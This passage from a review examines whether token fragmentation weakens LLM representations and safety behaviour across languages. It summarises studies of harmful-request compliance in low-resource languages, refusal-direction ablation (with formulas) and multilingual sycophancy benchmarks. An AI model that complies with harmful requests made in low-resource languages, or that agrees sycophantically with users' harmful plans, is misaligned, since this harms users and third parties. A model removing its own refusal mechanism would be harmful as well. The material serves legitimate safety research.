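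These findings all concern English words that also exist as single tokens. Busigin and Pinter say it is an open question whether the same mechanism handles words that always take several tokens, which may be most words in Khmer or Odia. The English results could overstate or understate how well models rebuild such words. A model has seen *poor* very often as one token but rarely as *po* + *or*, whereas it has always seen a given Gujarati word in roughly the same fragments. It therefore has more practice with the Gujarati split, but it has probably seen the Gujarati word far less often overall.

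### Gujarati, Burmese and other scripts

Mehta and colleagues studied naturally split words in 14 languages, half of them written in non-Latin scripts. Their main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose tokenizer fragments Odia, Burmese and Gujarati heavily. They ran Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test at every fragment instead of only the last.

In these experiments, the model built up words starting from the first token. For example, the tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model can repeat *Lay* from the hidden state at *ay* in the first layer, and the full name from the hidden state at *la* in the fifth. The same progressive merging occurs in several languages, including Gujarati, so detokenization also happens outside English and Latin script.

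In the low-resource languages, however, at least a third of the words tested could not be decoded from any layer, and the share was much higher in smaller models. Some of these failures probably come from the test itself. Qwen3.5-4B did worse than its size would suggest. Mehta and colleagues read its outputs and found that it had often started reasoning or given itself instructions instead of repeating the word. This happened at one or more layers for nearly half of the Gujarati words they sampled and 30% of the Odia words.

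If a model already builds a vector for a whole word, developers can use that vector to add the word to the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues introduced this method, which works as follows:

1. Collect candidate words from a sample of text in the language.
2. Keep the words that the model can repeat from a single hidden state.
3. Take the hidden state from the earliest layer that works and convert it into a vocabulary vector, using a mapping learned from the existing entries.
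4. Train the new vectors briefly and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 on Arabic Wikipedia. The expanded model predicted the next token correctly 53.2% of the time, almost the same as the original's 53.5%. When they started instead from the average of the fragments' vectors, accuracy was 21.1%. The hidden state evidently contains much more information about the word than that average does.

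Mehta and colleagues extended the method to parts of words, because one new fragment can reduce the number of tokens in many words. Their version, FragMend, adds two to three times as many entries from the same sample and saves up to three times as many tokens in languages such as Burmese. Initializing the new entries from hidden states gave accuracy about 20 points higher than simpler methods for several languages in non-Latin scripts, though averaging worked best for languages in Latin script. Choosing new entries by frequency, as BPE does, could save more tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 60 points.

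The new entries still have a cost, as accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test shows:

| Language | Original Qwen3 | Whole words added | FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Gujarati | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Odia | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Burmese | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |

Mehta and colleagues describe the loss compared with adding whole words as modest. That description fits the topic-classification test, where Gujarati scored slightly higher than with the original model, but not the reading-comprehension test, where Odia scored 19 points lower than with the original. Generating text took only 8% to 15% less time in these four languages. The new tokenizer could have encoded the Odia output in 47% fewer tokens than the old one, but the model often kept writing the old fragments.

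Rebuilt words therefore seem good enough to identify a topic but less reliable for close reading. It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the hidden states and how much from converting them into vocabulary vectors that are then trained only briefly.

### What happens to Arabic in the early layers

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) followed whole sentences through models they had trained themselves. The main models have 12 layers and 178 million parameters, and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that breaks down the output of the feed-forward layers into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of input. Researchers can then trace which features influence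 which others as the model produces an answer.

The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language but still split Arabic more than English, averaging 1.97 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.53 in English. Harrasse and colleagues classify 89% of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, the tokenizer splits the Arabic word *al-radar* ("the radar") into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, so neither the article *al-* nor the noun *radar* is a separate token.

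The models put fragmented words back together in their first four layers (0 to 3). In the middle layers, around layers 5 and 6, Arabic nevertheless activated many of the same features as the other languages. This overlap appeared at every proportion of English in the training data, and also in a model trained without any English.

Harrasse and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.82 between how heavily a language is split and how strongly its tokens connect to the features needed for the answer. They use this to explain the weaker results in Arabic. But they measured the connection from the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had combined the fragments. No fragment's vector (*al-r*, *ad* or *ar*) is likely to point to radar on its own, so the connection would be weak even if the model rebuilt the word perfectly two layers later. The correlation also covers only five languages.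 If each contributes one point, its *p*-value is about 0.09.

Other results from the same models suggest that some of the weakness lasts, though not all of it comes from the tokenizer. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of features for men and women that was active in most other languages. The model trained on 50% English had this group. Both models used the same tokenizer, so the difference must come from the training data.

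A second failure fits the tokenization explanation better. Even the model trained on equal shares of all five languages could not complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" in Arabic, although it succeeded in the other four. When Harrasse and colleagues strengthened the features for naming sports, the model gave the right answer. The features existed but were not active enough, possibly because the fragmented input activated them only weakly at first. Further training on Arabic also made the early layers better at assembling words, so the difficulty is partly due to too little training on Arabic.

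### A delay or a lasting loss

Fragmentation may only delay a model, which then rebuilds the word a few layers late and continues as usual, or it may cause a lasting loss of information in the later layers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that a long enough delay can become a loss. They gave three models English multiple-choice questions split into single characters, then checked how many of the original tokens they could recover from the hidden states at each layer.

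| Model | Drop in accuracy on four tests (points) | Original tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5–7.8 | 96–97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3–9.1 | 51–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8–35.8 | 56–71% |

Llama recovered more of the tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. The timing may explain this, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from the early layers onwards, accuracy fell sharply. Removing them only from the late layers made almost no difference, which suggests that the model no longer used them by then. A word recovered late is therefore of little use to the model, even if a researcher can read it perfectly from the hidden state.

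Llama was also the smallest of the three models, so its size may have contributed. Yang and colleagues found that, within a model family, early recovery was associated with smaller drops in accuracy, but they could not explain the differences between families.

A theoretical result also supports a lasting loss. Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, proved that splitting symbols into smaller units can make prediction worse even if the context window grows in proportion. Suppose a language has four symbols, written as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the model sees only the last three bits, 101. The final 1 could complete the symbol 01 or begin a new symbol after 10. The right prediction for the next bit may differ between the two cases, but the model cannot tell them apart.

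The proof applies to simple artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Real text often avoids this ambiguity. The marker bits in UTF-8 show which byte starts a character, so a model can identify its position within a Khmer character from a few bytes. Spaces mark word boundaries in many scripts, though not in Khmer or Thai, and a long context provides further clues. The theorem shows that a lasting loss is possible, but gives little reason to expect a large loss in a model with a long context window.

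For common English words, the evidence favours a delay of a few layers followed by a small loss, at least in the larger models. In low-resource languages with non-Latin scripts, some words probably suffer a lasting loss, since many fail the repetition test, though that test is imperfect. We don't know how much of that loss comes from fragmentation, because these words also appear least often in the training data.

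The Arabic results cannot settle this for larger models or more heavily split scripts. A 12-layer model that needs four layers to reassemble words uses a third of its depth, while a larger model has more layers available. But 1.97 tokens per word is mild fragmentation. Qwen2.5's tokenizer uses 6.57 tokens per word for Nepali, more than the longest splits Busigin and Pinter tested. None of these studies measured how many layers a model needs to rebuild words split into that many tokens when their script is rare in its training data.

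## Whether safety behaviour is weaker where text is more fragmented

The argument that fragmentation weakens safety behaviour can be set out in four steps:

1. Text in some scripts takes many more tokens than the same text in English.
2. A model represents a word less well when it receives the word in many fragments.
3. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by building on representations formed mostly from English text.
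4. A harmful request in a heavily fragmented script therefore triggers a refusal less often.

The token counts given earlier support the premise that some scripts are split into more tokens than others, though the size of the difference depends on the tokenizer. There is less support for the premise that this splitting worsens a model's representations, because nobody has separated its effect from that of scarce data in low-resource languages. Safety behaviour could also be weaker in those languages for a different reason, since models probably see few safety examples in them.

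### The gap between English and other languages

The most quoted figure is a rise in harmful output from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues repeat it in their 2026 abstract and credit it to *The Language Barrier*, a 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 19 languages, so the figure describes one model that is now several generations old. Lucas and colleagues also write that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refuses to produce in English, but they cite the same 2024 paper, which came out before GPT-5.

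The individual rates are 32% for Hausa, 38% for Igbo, 34% for Javanese and 28% for Kamba. People mostly write all four languages in Latin letters today, so these rates are weak evidence about non-Latin scripts, though they are better evidence about languages with little training text.

Other early results also showed a gap. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues (2024) found harmful content about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards.

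More recent measurements mostly show smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 in the other five languages combined (9.3%). Each of those five had between five and eight unsafe responses, too few to rank the languages. A small model labelled the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

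*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports safety scores for 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a combined set of 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect scores on both. The other 12 models score an average of 0.03 lower on the combined set than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. English makes up a quarter of the combined set, so the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger than the published difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages.

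Two Llama models in that comparison have the same tokenizer but different gaps. Llama 3 8B loses 0.08 when the other languages are included, while Llama 3.3 70B loses nothing. A larger and more thoroughly trained model can apparently make up for any effect fragmentation has in these languages.

Pooled results make it harder to find a weak language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives combined figures for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. On claude.ai, which adds such instructions, the figure was 99.53%.

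If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts, one language could be as low as 62.7% under the lower figure, provided the other six were at 100%. Under the higher figure, no language could be below 96.7%, so any gap among these seven languages on the website must be small. But the list leaves out Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Odia, which many tokenizers fragment far more.

Even when developers test in more languages, an average score can hide a bad failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores in ten languages for Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023. It averaged 69.3 out of 100, but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali.

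Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The analysis separates a model's general robustness, the difficulty of a prompt, the difficulty of a language, and any extra gap for a particular prompt in a particular language. The extra gaps were concentrated in lower-resource languages and in topics such as theft and weapons, and severe mistranslations caused some of the largest ones. Fragmentation should affect nearly every prompt in a language, so it does not easily explain a gap that depends on the topic.

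*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 Indian languages and found that some models also refused harmless prompts too often in low-resource scripts. It reports that safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. A prompt counts only when all 12 languages agree, so it takes little disagreement to produce a figure this low. If each version independently had an 84% chance of the usual judgment, all 12 would receive it about 12% of the time.

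Studies of jailbreak attempts also find that safe behaviour in English often doesn't carry over to other languages. However, Migone (2026) warns in *Global Security Blind Spots* that failed translations partly explain which language families look worst.

### Whether the less safe languages are the more fragmented ones

A language gap supports the argument only if it follows fragmentation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages, translated the responses back into English, and used a classifier to count how often the model complied. These are some of the compliance rates:

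| Language (script) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French (Latin) | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Chinese (Han) | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai (Thai) | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean (Hangul) | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba is by far the worst for all three models, although it uses Latin letters. Among Chinese, French and Arabic, Llama 3's tokenizer needs the fewest tokens for Chinese and the most for Arabic. Llama complies most in Chinese of these three, whereas it would comply least in Chinese if fragmentation determined the order.

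The older ChatGPT scores that Yong and colleagues reprint are also hard to explain by fragmentation alone. Hindi took 4.8 times as many tokens as English on ChatGPT's tokenizer, yet its harmlessness score was 81.7, only 3.6 points below German. Bengali took modestly more tokens, 5.9 times as many as English, but scored 62.6, 19 points below Hindi.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tests Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, English and Yoruba. The first three all use Cyrillic, so they can be compared within one script. The paper also lists how much language technology and data is available for each language, on a scale from 0 to 5.

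| Language | Script | Resource class | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9% |

Compliance is higher in lower-resource languages, whichever script they use. This rules out script as the main cause here, but it doesn't rule out fragmentation, because Ivanova gives no token counts and a tokenizer trained on little Bashkir or Tajik probably splits both more than Belarusian.

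The compliance rates may also overstate the harm. Any response that is not a refusal counts as compliance, including a confused answer to a request the model did not understand. In Belarusian, 24% of responses counted as compliance but only 16% as successful attacks. The difference could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably understands less well. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

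Tests outside safety give a better idea of when fragmentation matters. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) examines how well models match names written in Devanagari and Latin script. The difference in tokens per word between the two versions did not predict the difference in behaviour (correlations of 0.02 and 0.06, neither significant). However, fragmentation was weakly linked to the benefit of replacing a Devanagari name with the Latin form that people use. The average benefit rose from 3.78 in the least fragmented quarter of names to 6.34 in the most fragmented.

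The number of tokens does not seem to be the whole problem, since only some Latin spellings help. Automatically converting names into Latin letters lowered performance in most cases, while using the Latin spellings people actually use improved it, so models seem to benefit from having seen a spelling before. Two models that fragmented Devanagari about half as much as a third also had gaps similar in size to the third's.

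*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares dates within the same language, which holds the amount of training text in that language constant. In Hausa, models did worse on more fragmented dates, with correlations of −0.58 and −0.74 on two tasks. The correlations were weak in English, German and Chinese. Unusual date formats may be both rarer and more fragmented, but the pattern suggests that fragmentation does more harm when a model has had little training text in the language. For safety, this would put the greatest risk in languages with both problems, where their effects are also hardest to separate.

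### Whether refusal has the same representation in every language

The premise about safety training is easier to test, because researchers can look for refusal in the hidden states. Wang and colleagues used a method from earlier work on English. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model, averaged the hidden states for each group at the same layer and position, and subtracted one average from the other:

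**r** = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a vector called the refusal direction. To test whether it matters, they removed it from every hidden state **x** by subtracting the part of **x** that points along it:

**x′** = **x** − **r̂**(**r̂** · **x**)

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. If the model stops refusing, the direction was necessary for refusal. They also did the reverse, adding the vector at one layer to see whether refusals increased.

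They took these measurements at the markers that the chat format puts after the user's request. Those markers are the same tokens in every language, so there is no need to decide which fragment of a Khmer or Thai word to compare with which English word.

Removing a direction found with English prompts sharply increased compliance in all the other languages. Removing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect, and compliance usually rose to 90% or more. The directions were also close to parallel. These results support the idea that refusal relies on a representation shared between languages, and that both Thai and Latin script can activate it.

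The models separated the two groups of prompts less clearly outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's closeness to its own group with its closeness to the other (1 means perfectly separate groups). In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. They conclude that weak separation leaves these languages more vulnerable.

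But the silhouette scores do not explain the differences between those languages. Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba prompts and 3.5% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that still lies too close to the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is not a good measure of whether a model will refuse.

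Ivanova repeated the experiment with the three Cyrillic languages. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The direction therefore has some effect in all three languages, though the model rarely activates it on its own in Bashkir or Tajik.

Removing a direction is harder to interpret when the model already complies with nearly everything. Ivanova therefore divided the increase in compliance by the largest increase possible:

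Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

By this measure, the direction found with English prompts has large effects in every language. The directions found with Bashkir and Tajik prompts have almost no effect or a negative effect in both of those languages. This may be because the model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, so harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic but not in whether the model is about to refuse.

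Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (Δ = 0.30). These results do not quite support Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have little or no effect in any language. Part of the shared direction seems to be present in Tajik, but mixed with other differences between the prompts.

The layer results are not clear evidence that fragmentation is the cause either. Ivanova found the English refusal direction at layer 30. Bashkir's refusal signal was most similar to it around layers 35 to 40, which would fit if the model needed extra layers to combine tokens into Bashkir words. But Tajik's was most similar around layers 20 to 25, earlier than in English. These results come from one model. A better test would measure languages with known token premiums on several models.

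### A test of sycophancy in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that fragmentation weakens safety training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or want to do something harmful. The paper compares the probabilities a model assigns to two prepared responses, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses. Earlier multilingual benchmarks, such as LinguaSafe (15 languages) and ML-Bench&Guard (20 languages), instead grade the text a model writes.

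Shah and colleagues wrote 150 pairs of responses on each of 33 topics and translated them into 38 languages. For example, a user who plans to evade taxes through an offshore company asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. One response agrees and praises the plan, while the other points out that the plan is illegal. Across six models, this makes 1,128,600 comparisons.

They divided the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five "zero-shot" languages. The zero-shot languages (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia) are nearly absent from the data normally used to train assistants. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model preferred the agreeing response. The last two columns give the increase from high-resource to zero-shot languages, in percentage points.

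| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Unseen | Increase, all topics | Increase, dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 | 28.8 |
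| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 | 40.9 |

Every model agreed with users more often in the unseen languages. The increase was about the same on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and drug use, as on neutral ones, such as diet and technology. Several models preferred the agreeing response more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Shah and colleagues see this as a failure of safety training to give extra protection where it matters most. The models may instead have become worse at telling the two responses apart. A model that chose at random would agree 50% of the time, and the averages for the unseen languages all moved towards that figure, with three ending slightly above it. An equal increase on harmless topics also fits a general loss of understanding. The rates above 70% need further explanation.

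Copying is one possible explanation. In the published examples, the agreeing response tends to reuse more of the user's wording. When a user praises "strict authoritarian governments" over "messy democracies", the agreeing response repeats both phrases and the other response repeats neither. A model with very limited ability in Khmer can still predict text that repeats the prompt, so it might assign the agreeing response a higher probability without having anything like an opinion.

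Shah and colleagues also tried to predict each language's sycophancy rate from its resource group, language family and script. Resource group alone explained 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding family and script raised this to between 61% and 91%. They report that Khmer, Lao and Myanmar scripts are associated with more sycophancy, and Latin and Devanagari with less, but give no coefficients.

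The increase is weaker evidence than it looks. The 38 languages use 18 scripts, 13 of which are used by only one language in the sample. If such a script has its own coefficient, the regression can fit its language perfectly, so an effect of Khmer script cannot be distinguished from an effect of the Khmer language. If every family and script has its own category, the full regression has 26 independent coefficients for 38 languages, 23 more than with resource groups alone. Since the resource groups leave 35 degrees of freedom, adding 23 random predictors would on average explain 23/35, or about two thirds, of the remaining variation. Family and script explained between 42% and 67% of that variation. Merging rare scripts into larger groups would reduce the number of coefficients and make the increase better evidence.

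The apparent benefit of Devanagari also fits poorly with the fragmentation argument. Regmi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's tokenizer cuts words at vowel signs, so it fragments Hindi and Nepali heavily no matter how much text they have. Devanagari may look protective because Hindi probably has more training text than most of the other languages in the low-resource group.

Shah and colleagues argue that fertility (tokens per word) explains why safety training fails. They describe its correlation with sycophancy as strong for the general-purpose models, but they present the evidence in appendix charts and give no coefficient in the text or tables.

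Shah and colleagues define a word as the text between two spaces. In Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five unseen languages, that is a whole phrase. The same problem affects Thai, Chinese and Japanese in the high-resource group. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) divides by characters for such scripts, and finds that Gemma 3 needs only 0.37 tokens per character for Thai. At that rate, a 30-character Thai phrase without spaces would take about 11 tokens, so dividing by spaces would give a fertility of about 11. These errors could strengthen or weaken the correlation, since they affect languages at both ends of the resource scale. Token premiums would avoid them, and Shah and colleagues could calculate these premiums from their own translated prompts.

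Shah and colleagues base their main causal argument on Sarvam-M and Gemma 3. Neither model was much more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which consists mostly of South Asian languages, than in the high-resource group. Shah and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently. Both models did worse in the unseen languages, where fertility reportedly rises steeply. The researchers call this "causal evidence that safety alignment is intrinsically bound to vocabulary coverage".

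But developers who adapt a model to Indian languages usually also train it on more text and example conversations in those languages. Shah and colleagues name training data as the deciding factor when they present the results. A comparison of models that differ in both training data and tokenizer cannot show which one made the difference.

If fertility drove sycophancy, these two models should show the link clearly, with few tokens and little sycophancy in Indian languages and more of both in the unseen ones. Shah and colleagues instead report in the appendix that fertility and sycophancy are dissociated in these models. They attribute this to the special vocabularies, but a special vocabulary should change a language's fertility without removing the link between fertility and behaviour.

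**How the score treats tokens.** For a response of *N* tokens, the score is the average log-probability per token:

*S* = (1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Averaging log-probability over tokens keeps a long response from scoring lower just because it is long, but it also makes the choice depend on how the tokenizer splits each response. Suppose a model gives the agreeing response a total log-probability of −40 and the disagreeing one −45. If the tokenizer splits them into 20 and 25 tokens, the averages are −2.0 and −1.8, and the disagreeing response scores higher. If another tokenizer splits them into 120 and 110 tokens and the totals stay the same, the averages are −0.33 and −0.41, and the agreeing response scores higher.

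The result can change when some words are split into more tokens than others, though not when every word is split equally. Easily guessed fragments pull the average score per token towards zero, so some of the measured effect of fragmentation could come from how the score is calculated. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens would remove the score's dependence on token count.

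Shah and colleagues also argue that broken grammar in written Khmer answers could make agreement hard to grade, that closed models do not reveal the probabilities their method needs, and that people with limited internet access are more likely to run small open models. They had two fluent speakers check the translations in each language. The speakers gave the same rating 90.2% of the time, which does not show how often they found a translation accurate. Translation quality may still differ between language groups, because one of the three translation systems translated only into high-resource languages and another only into low-resource and unseen ones.

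The existing results would allow two fairer comparisons. Comparing Assamese with Bengali would hold the script constant, since they share one but only Assamese is in the unseen group. Comparing models on the same language would show whether those that split it into more tokens agree with users more often, after adjusting for each model's overall rate of agreement. This would hold the language and translation constant, but not the training data. The published averages give little reason to expect a strong effect. Khmer takes 8.5 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's tokenizer and 2.4 times as many with Gemma 3's, yet across the five unseen languages sycophancy rose by 11.1 points in Llama 3.1 and 13.1 in Gemma 3.

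## What happens when only the tokenization changes

The languages in the sycophancy study differed in fragmentation, but also in training data and perhaps in translation quality. A cleaner test keeps the model and the text the same and changes only how the text is split into tokens. This is possible because a vocabulary usually allows many splits of the same string, even though the tokenizer always produces the same one.

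### Eight ways to split one word

Most tokenizers have a single token for the English word *time*. If the vocabulary also contains all the shorter pieces, there are seven other ways to write it:

| Number of tokens | Possible splits |
|---|---|
| 1 | time |
| 2 | t + ime, ti + me, tim + e |
| 3 | t + i + me, t + im + e, ti + m + e |
| 4 | t + i + m + e |

The split that the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization, and all the others are non-canonical. A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps, each of which can be cut or left intact, so the word has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. Ten four-letter words like *time* together have up to 8¹⁰ splits, which is over a billion. Real vocabularies lack some of the pieces, but a whole sentence usually still has an enormous number of splits.

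Researchers bypass the tokenizer and give the model a non-canonical list of tokens, meaning one the tokenizer would not produce for that text. Every version decodes to the same text, so the language, the meaning and the amount of training text in that language stay the same. Any change in the answers must come from the split. However, developers train models almost entirely on canonical splits, so a non-canonical split is also unfamiliar input.

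Models can perform well on English text split in unfamiliar ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that, across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance when text was split randomly, and up to 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Some models lose much more, as Llama 3.2 3B did in the character-splitting test described earlier.

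### Results in 27 languages

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks, including reading comprehension, school science and maths problems. They re-split the whole user prompt, with its instructions and answer choices, but left the system prompt and chat markers unchanged. They chose splits at random, with every possible split equally likely, so most had many tokens. The word *time*, for example, is normally one token, but its eight possible splits average 2.5.

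| Model | Average score, canonical | Relative drop, random splits | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

A relative drop of 23.7% would turn a score of 60 into about 46. Llama and Qwen score almost the same with canonical tokenization, but Llama's score drops twice as much with random splits, so robustness depends on more than ability. Larger models do a little better. On one reading test, the drop was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

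The losses could come from longer input or from unfamiliar token boundaries. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with splits that had nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. They report that the gap largely persists, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. With up to 5% more tokens than normal, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages, from almost nothing in English to 7.8 points in Hungarian. With unrestricted random splits, accuracy fell by 6.5 points for Qwen3, which is apparently the model in this test. Boundaries matter even when length hardly changes, but more than half of the loss appeared only with heavier splitting. Heavier splitting also moves more boundaries, so the test can't fully separate the two causes.

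Ghosh and Jyothi also conclude that languages with more fragmentation are significantly more sensitive to non-canonical splits. Their regression is narrower because it compares questions within each language. It estimates whether a model is less likely to answer a re-split question correctly when the question's canonical form has more tokens per word, controlling for whether the model answered the canonical version correctly. The coefficient is negative in all four languages they list, but much further from zero in English (−1.11) and Chinese (−0.97) than in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14).

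A second experiment doesn't show a clear link with fragmentation either. Ghosh and Jyothi used hidden states to match sentences with their translations, and re-splitting the text made the matches less accurate. Accuracy fell most for Thai, but it also fell a lot for widely used European languages, and less for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of vocabulary, training data and other differences between languages.

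### The nine languages outside the main result

The 27 languages do not include Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil or Telugu. Qwen3's canonical tokenization already splits text in these nine languages almost into single characters, which leaves little room for a different split. All except Armenian use abugidas, and Qwen3's pre-tokenization pattern cuts words in these eight languages at every vowel sign.

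Ghosh and Jyothi count about 13 possible splits of an average Gujarati sentence with Qwen3's tokenizer and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's. The Qwen3 count evidently leaves out splits inside a character, since the tokenizer can also write each Gujarati letter as three separate bytes, which would make the count enormous. The test therefore doesn't cover the fragmentation that Llama's tokenizer often produces in Khmer, where a token can hold less than a letter.

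Leaving these languages out makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also removes much of the heaviest fragmentation from the main result. Of the 27 remaining languages, 18 use Latin letters. Khmer, Burmese and Odia are not in the study at all.

Ghosh and Jyothi give separate results on the science questions for seven of the nine languages:

| Language | Qwen3, canonical | Qwen3, single characters | Gemma 3, canonical | Gemma 3, single characters |
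|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Gujarati | 54.3% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| Kannada | 47.4% | 43.8% | 56.7% | 39.6% |
| Malayalam | 38.8% | 34.0% | 46.2% | 35.5% |
| Nepali | 57.4% | 48.1% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Tamil | 36.1% | 31.8% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Telugu | 42.7% | 42.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |

Gemma's tokenizer leaves more room for re-splitting, and the model's scores fall further. With random splits, its average in these languages drops by 14%, compared with 10% in the main group on the same questions. With single characters, it drops by 24%, slightly less than the main group's 27%.

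But guessing alone would get about 25% of these questions right, so a low score has less room to fall. If we count only the accuracy above 25%, Gemma loses 26% with random splits in these languages and 14% in the main group. With single characters, it loses 45% and 38%. The corrected figures suggest that these languages are more sensitive, though Gemma was probably also trained on less data in them.

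### Training on several splits of the same text

Ghosh and Jyothi tried to make Qwen3 more robust by training a small set of added weights on 1,116 English science questions. In one version, they used 30 copies of each question, all split into tokens in the usual way. In another, the 30 copies were split in a wide range of ways. The table gives average accuracy across all test languages.

| Training | Canonical | Random splits | Single characters |
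|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

The training questions were all in English, but accuracy also rose in the other languages. Most of the gain came from practice on the questions, since repeating the canonical split accounts for 1.9 of the 3.0 points gained on random splits.

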